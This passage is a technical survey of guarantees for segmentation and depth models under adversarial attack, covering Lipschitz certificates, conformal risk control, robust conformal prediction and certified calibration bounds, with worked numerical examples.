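Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the noisy copies by limiting how sharply the network can respond to its input. Their network has a known Lipschitz constant, *L*, which means that moving the image by a distance *r* moves the list of all class scores by at most *L* × *r*. To flip a pixel, an attack must close the gap *m* between its two highest scores. The cheapest way is to lower one score and raise the other by *m*/2, which moves the output by *m*/√2. The pixel's certified radius is therefore

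*R* = *m*/(√2 *L*).

The limit applies to all the scores together, so the squared radii of the flipped pixels cannot add up to more than the square of the attack's size. If every pixel had a radius of 0.02, an attack of size 0.1 could flip at most 25 of them, although it would be large enough to flip any one of them alone.

On Cityscapes, the Lipschitz network certified 81.8 per cent of pixels as correct under any attack within a budget of 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify certified 83.1 per cent, using 80 copies and about a minute per image. At a budget of 0.17, the Lipschitz network certified 77.3 per cent and SegCertify, with 120 copies, certified 84.8 per cent. The Lipschitz network's speed comes with lower accuracy and a narrower choice of architecture, since standard transformer attention has no Lipschitz constant. A third method, LocalizedLP, uses the fact that outputs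 depend mostly on nearby pixels, but it took 153,600 copies and 20 minutes per image.

The score gap can also serve as an uncertainty map with a guarantee. An attack of size ε can change the gap at a pixel by at most √2 *L*ε, so a pixel with a larger gap on the attacked image had the same label on the clean one. Marking all the other pixels therefore catches every error the attack introduced. Massena and colleagues call this kind of certificate "stability", and it needs no reference labels. Their accuracy certificates do need reference labels, so they are useful for testing a model but not for checking its output in use.

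Such bounds can be weak in practice. For polyps in endoscopy images, an attack of size 0.1 could make the network miss at most 61 per cent of polyp pixels, and an attack of size 0.3 at most 87 per cent. On a set of pet photographs, real attacks did less damage than the bounds allowed, and the difference grew with attack size.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its output includes the true answer, while assuming little about the model. It needs held-out labelled examples that are exchangeable with the new one, meaning that their order carries no information (*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, 2025).

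Suppose a classifier is tested on 999 held-out images, and each image is scored as one minus the probability the classifier gave its correct class. The 900th smallest score is the cutoff for including the correct class 90 per cent of the time. If that cutoff is 0.7, the output for a new image is the set of all classes with a probability of at least 0.3. Applied to pixels, the rule would return only "road" for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It would return both "road" and "pavement" for 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a set with more than one class marks the pixel as uncertain.

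Pixels in the same image tend to be right or wrong together, so it is safer to treat the image as the unit. Conformal risk control gives each held-out image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of tumour pixels that the mask misses. One then widens the mask, for example by lowering its probability threshold, until

(*n* × average loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *n* is the number of held-out images. With 99 images and a target of 5 per cent, the average loss has to be at most 4.04 per cent. The expected loss on the next exchangeable image is then at most 5 per cent, provided that widening the mask never increases the loss.

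*Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) instead adds a margin around the predicted mask. It uses held-out images to choose how many small steps the mask must grow to cover the missing pixels. In one example with a blood cell, the number was six. This suits errors along an object's outline, but it doesn't help if an attack removes the object from the prediction entirely, because there is no mask to grow.

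### What the average leaves out

The guarantee covers only the average loss over images. A model that misses 1 per cent of object pixels by day and 41 per cent at night has an average loss of 5 per cent if one image in ten was taken at night. The guarantee also does not cover each pixel, so the missed 5 per cent could be all the pixels of one pedestrian. Barber and colleagues have shown that no method can give a useful guarantee for every input without further assumptions about the data.

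An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker alters the test image but not the held-out ones. In the example above, an attack that moves a probability of 0.98 from road to pavement raises the score of the correct class from 0.02 to about 0.99. The threshold is still 0.7, so the set contains only pavement. If the attacker does this to every image, coverage can fall from 90 per cent to zero. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Gendler and colleagues demonstrated this failure for classifiers under attacks with a limited Euclidean norm.

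### A separate threshold for each class

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) sets thresholds for each predicted class to make the guarantee less of an average. Its pipeline fine-tunes a segmentation network to output a Dirichlet distribution and uses that to compute aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at each pixel. For each class, it finds the highest uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted held-out pixels within the target. The model abstains on a new pixel unless its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are both within their thresholds.

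The researchers tested three networks on street scenes they filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The networks classified each pixel as path, obstacle or background. Other models and image-processing rules produced the reference labels, and people checked only some of them. For a target error rate of 1 per cent, the table shows the share of pixels accepted and the share of accepted pixels that were wrong.

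| Network | Path | Obstacle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% / 0.5% | 67.2% / 37.4% | 96.2% / 0.4% |
| Mask2Former | 93.4% / 1.3% | 93.3% / 65.0% | 93.6% / 1.1% |
| SegFormer | 99.2% / 98.0% | 89.1% / 0.6% | 99.9% / 0.3% |

Four of the nine results meet the target, two narrowly miss it, and three are far above it. The three high values are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Of the pixels that DINOv2 labelled as obstacle, 84 per cent were correct. Even if the thresholds had accepted every wrong pixel, errors could make up at most about 23 per cent of the accepted pixels, not 37 per cent. The tables may contain mistakes, or the risk may have been calculated differently from the printed definition.

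The selection rule also gives a weaker guarantee than standard conformal risk control. It does not correct for the number of held-out images. The standard proof also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases, but the error rate among accepted pixels can rise or fall.

Any choice of thresholds is limited by the quality of the network's uncertainty estimates. Mask2Former had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the three networks, yet its average entropy was 1.07 at right pixels and 1.08 at wrong ones, both close to the maximum of 1.10. The thresholds also controlled risk less well after a change of dataset, and the researchers recommend monitoring and recalibration. They did not test attacks, and recalibrating on past images would not restore the guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

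### Coverage that survives an attack

Robust conformal prediction restores coverage by assuming the attack has changed the score as much as it could. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes the general method, which is to compute how far any perturbation within the budget could move each class's score and include every class that might have qualified without the attack.

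Gendler and colleagues did this with randomized smoothing. Their method, RSCP, averages a score between 0 and 1 over noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. According to *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), a perturbation of size ε can change the result by at most ε/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by that amount.

The guarantee requires larger sets. If the threshold on the averaged score is 0.7, a class needs an average probability of at least 0.3 to be included. The threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.52 on the transformed scale. The table shows how the requirement changes, with σ = 0.25, for a pixel with average probabilities of 0.60 for road, 0.28 for pavement and 0.12 for grass.

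| Attack size, ε | Raised threshold | Probability a class needs | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.30 | road |
| 0.125 | 1.02 | 0.15 | road, pavement |
| 0.25 | 1.52 | 0.06 | road, pavement, grass |

The last set is certain to contain the true class because it contains every class, but it gives no information about the pixel. Such trivial sets also occur in practice. The original method did not properly account for the error from using a finite number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues corrected this, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the corrected version, RSCP+, often produces trivial sets. Yan and colleagues therefore also proposed changes to the scores and to training that make the sets smaller.

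Later work has tried to reduce the computation. Lipschitz-bounded networks give a bound on the score directly. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes two ways to apply the bounds. One is to bound the score of each test image when it arrives. The other is to bound the held-out scores beforehand and use a more cautious threshold from then on, so the deployed system does not have to compute the bounds.

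These methods give one set of labels for each whole image. No published method appears to give conformal coverage for segmentation under worst-case attack. Applying a classifier's method to every pixel would raise the same two problems as in SegCertify: the number of simultaneous tests is very large, and a few unstable pixels invalidate a joint guarantee.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation of perturbed images, but its guarantee covers only randomly drawn perturbations. The method samples perturbations from a chosen distribution, such as random darkening of bright pixels, and uses them to construct a range for every class score. It counts a pixel as robust if the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout these ranges. With 8,000 calibration samples, there is 99.7 per cent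 confidence that the ranges hold for at least 99.9 per cent of perturbations from the same distribution. An attacker may find a perturbation in the remaining 0.1 per cent. The analysis is also slow, taking an average of 18 minutes for the CamVid model.

### Certified bounds on calibration

A certificate can also bound how much an attack damages calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds for image classifiers, using ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

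The Brier score is easier to bound than ECE, because each prediction contributes to it separately. If a certificate shows that a prediction stays right and its confidence stays between 0.70 and 0.95, the prediction contributes at most (1 − 0.70)², or 0.09. For ECE, the worst confidence for one prediction depends on which others fall into the same bin, since overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Emde and colleagues therefore search for the worst case by optimising over all predictions together, which gives only approximate bounds.

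*CalCErt* (2026) applies the idea to medical image classifiers without retraining them, and bounds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin. The method estimates how fast the model's confidence can change near each image, then adds an allowance for the limited number of test images. Its bounds were tight enough to be informative across 11 tasks, four network designs and five kinds of perturbation. But if the method underestimates how fast confidence can change, an attack could push the gap past the guaranteed bound.

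Neither method covers segmentation. Extending them to pixels would limit miscalibration under attack but would not locate the errors.

### Depth

Very few mathematical guarantees are available for depth models. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, describe randomized smoothing for continuous outputs as under-explored. Their certificate limits how far an attack can move the smoothed prediction. Using the smoothed model's gradient as well as its average output gave much tighter limits than an earlier method, α-smoothing. They demonstrated this on MNIST rotation, a task far simpler than predicting a distance at every pixel.

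Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020 and applied to object detectors, could in principle work for depth. It predicts depth on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median at each pixel. The limit on how fast a vote can change also applies to the share of copies that put the pixel nearer than a given distance. With σ = 0.25 and an attack of size 0.17, the median for the clean image must lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predictions on noisy copies of the attacked image.

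If those percentiles are 9.5 and 10.5 metres at a pixel, the attack has moved its median depth by less than a metre. A pixel with percentiles of 6 and 20 metres should be flagged. A real system would need wider intervals to allow for the limited number of copies and the many pixels. The true distance could also lie outside the interval, because the method limits only the effect of the attack, not the model's existing error. No published study appears to have tried this on depth maps.
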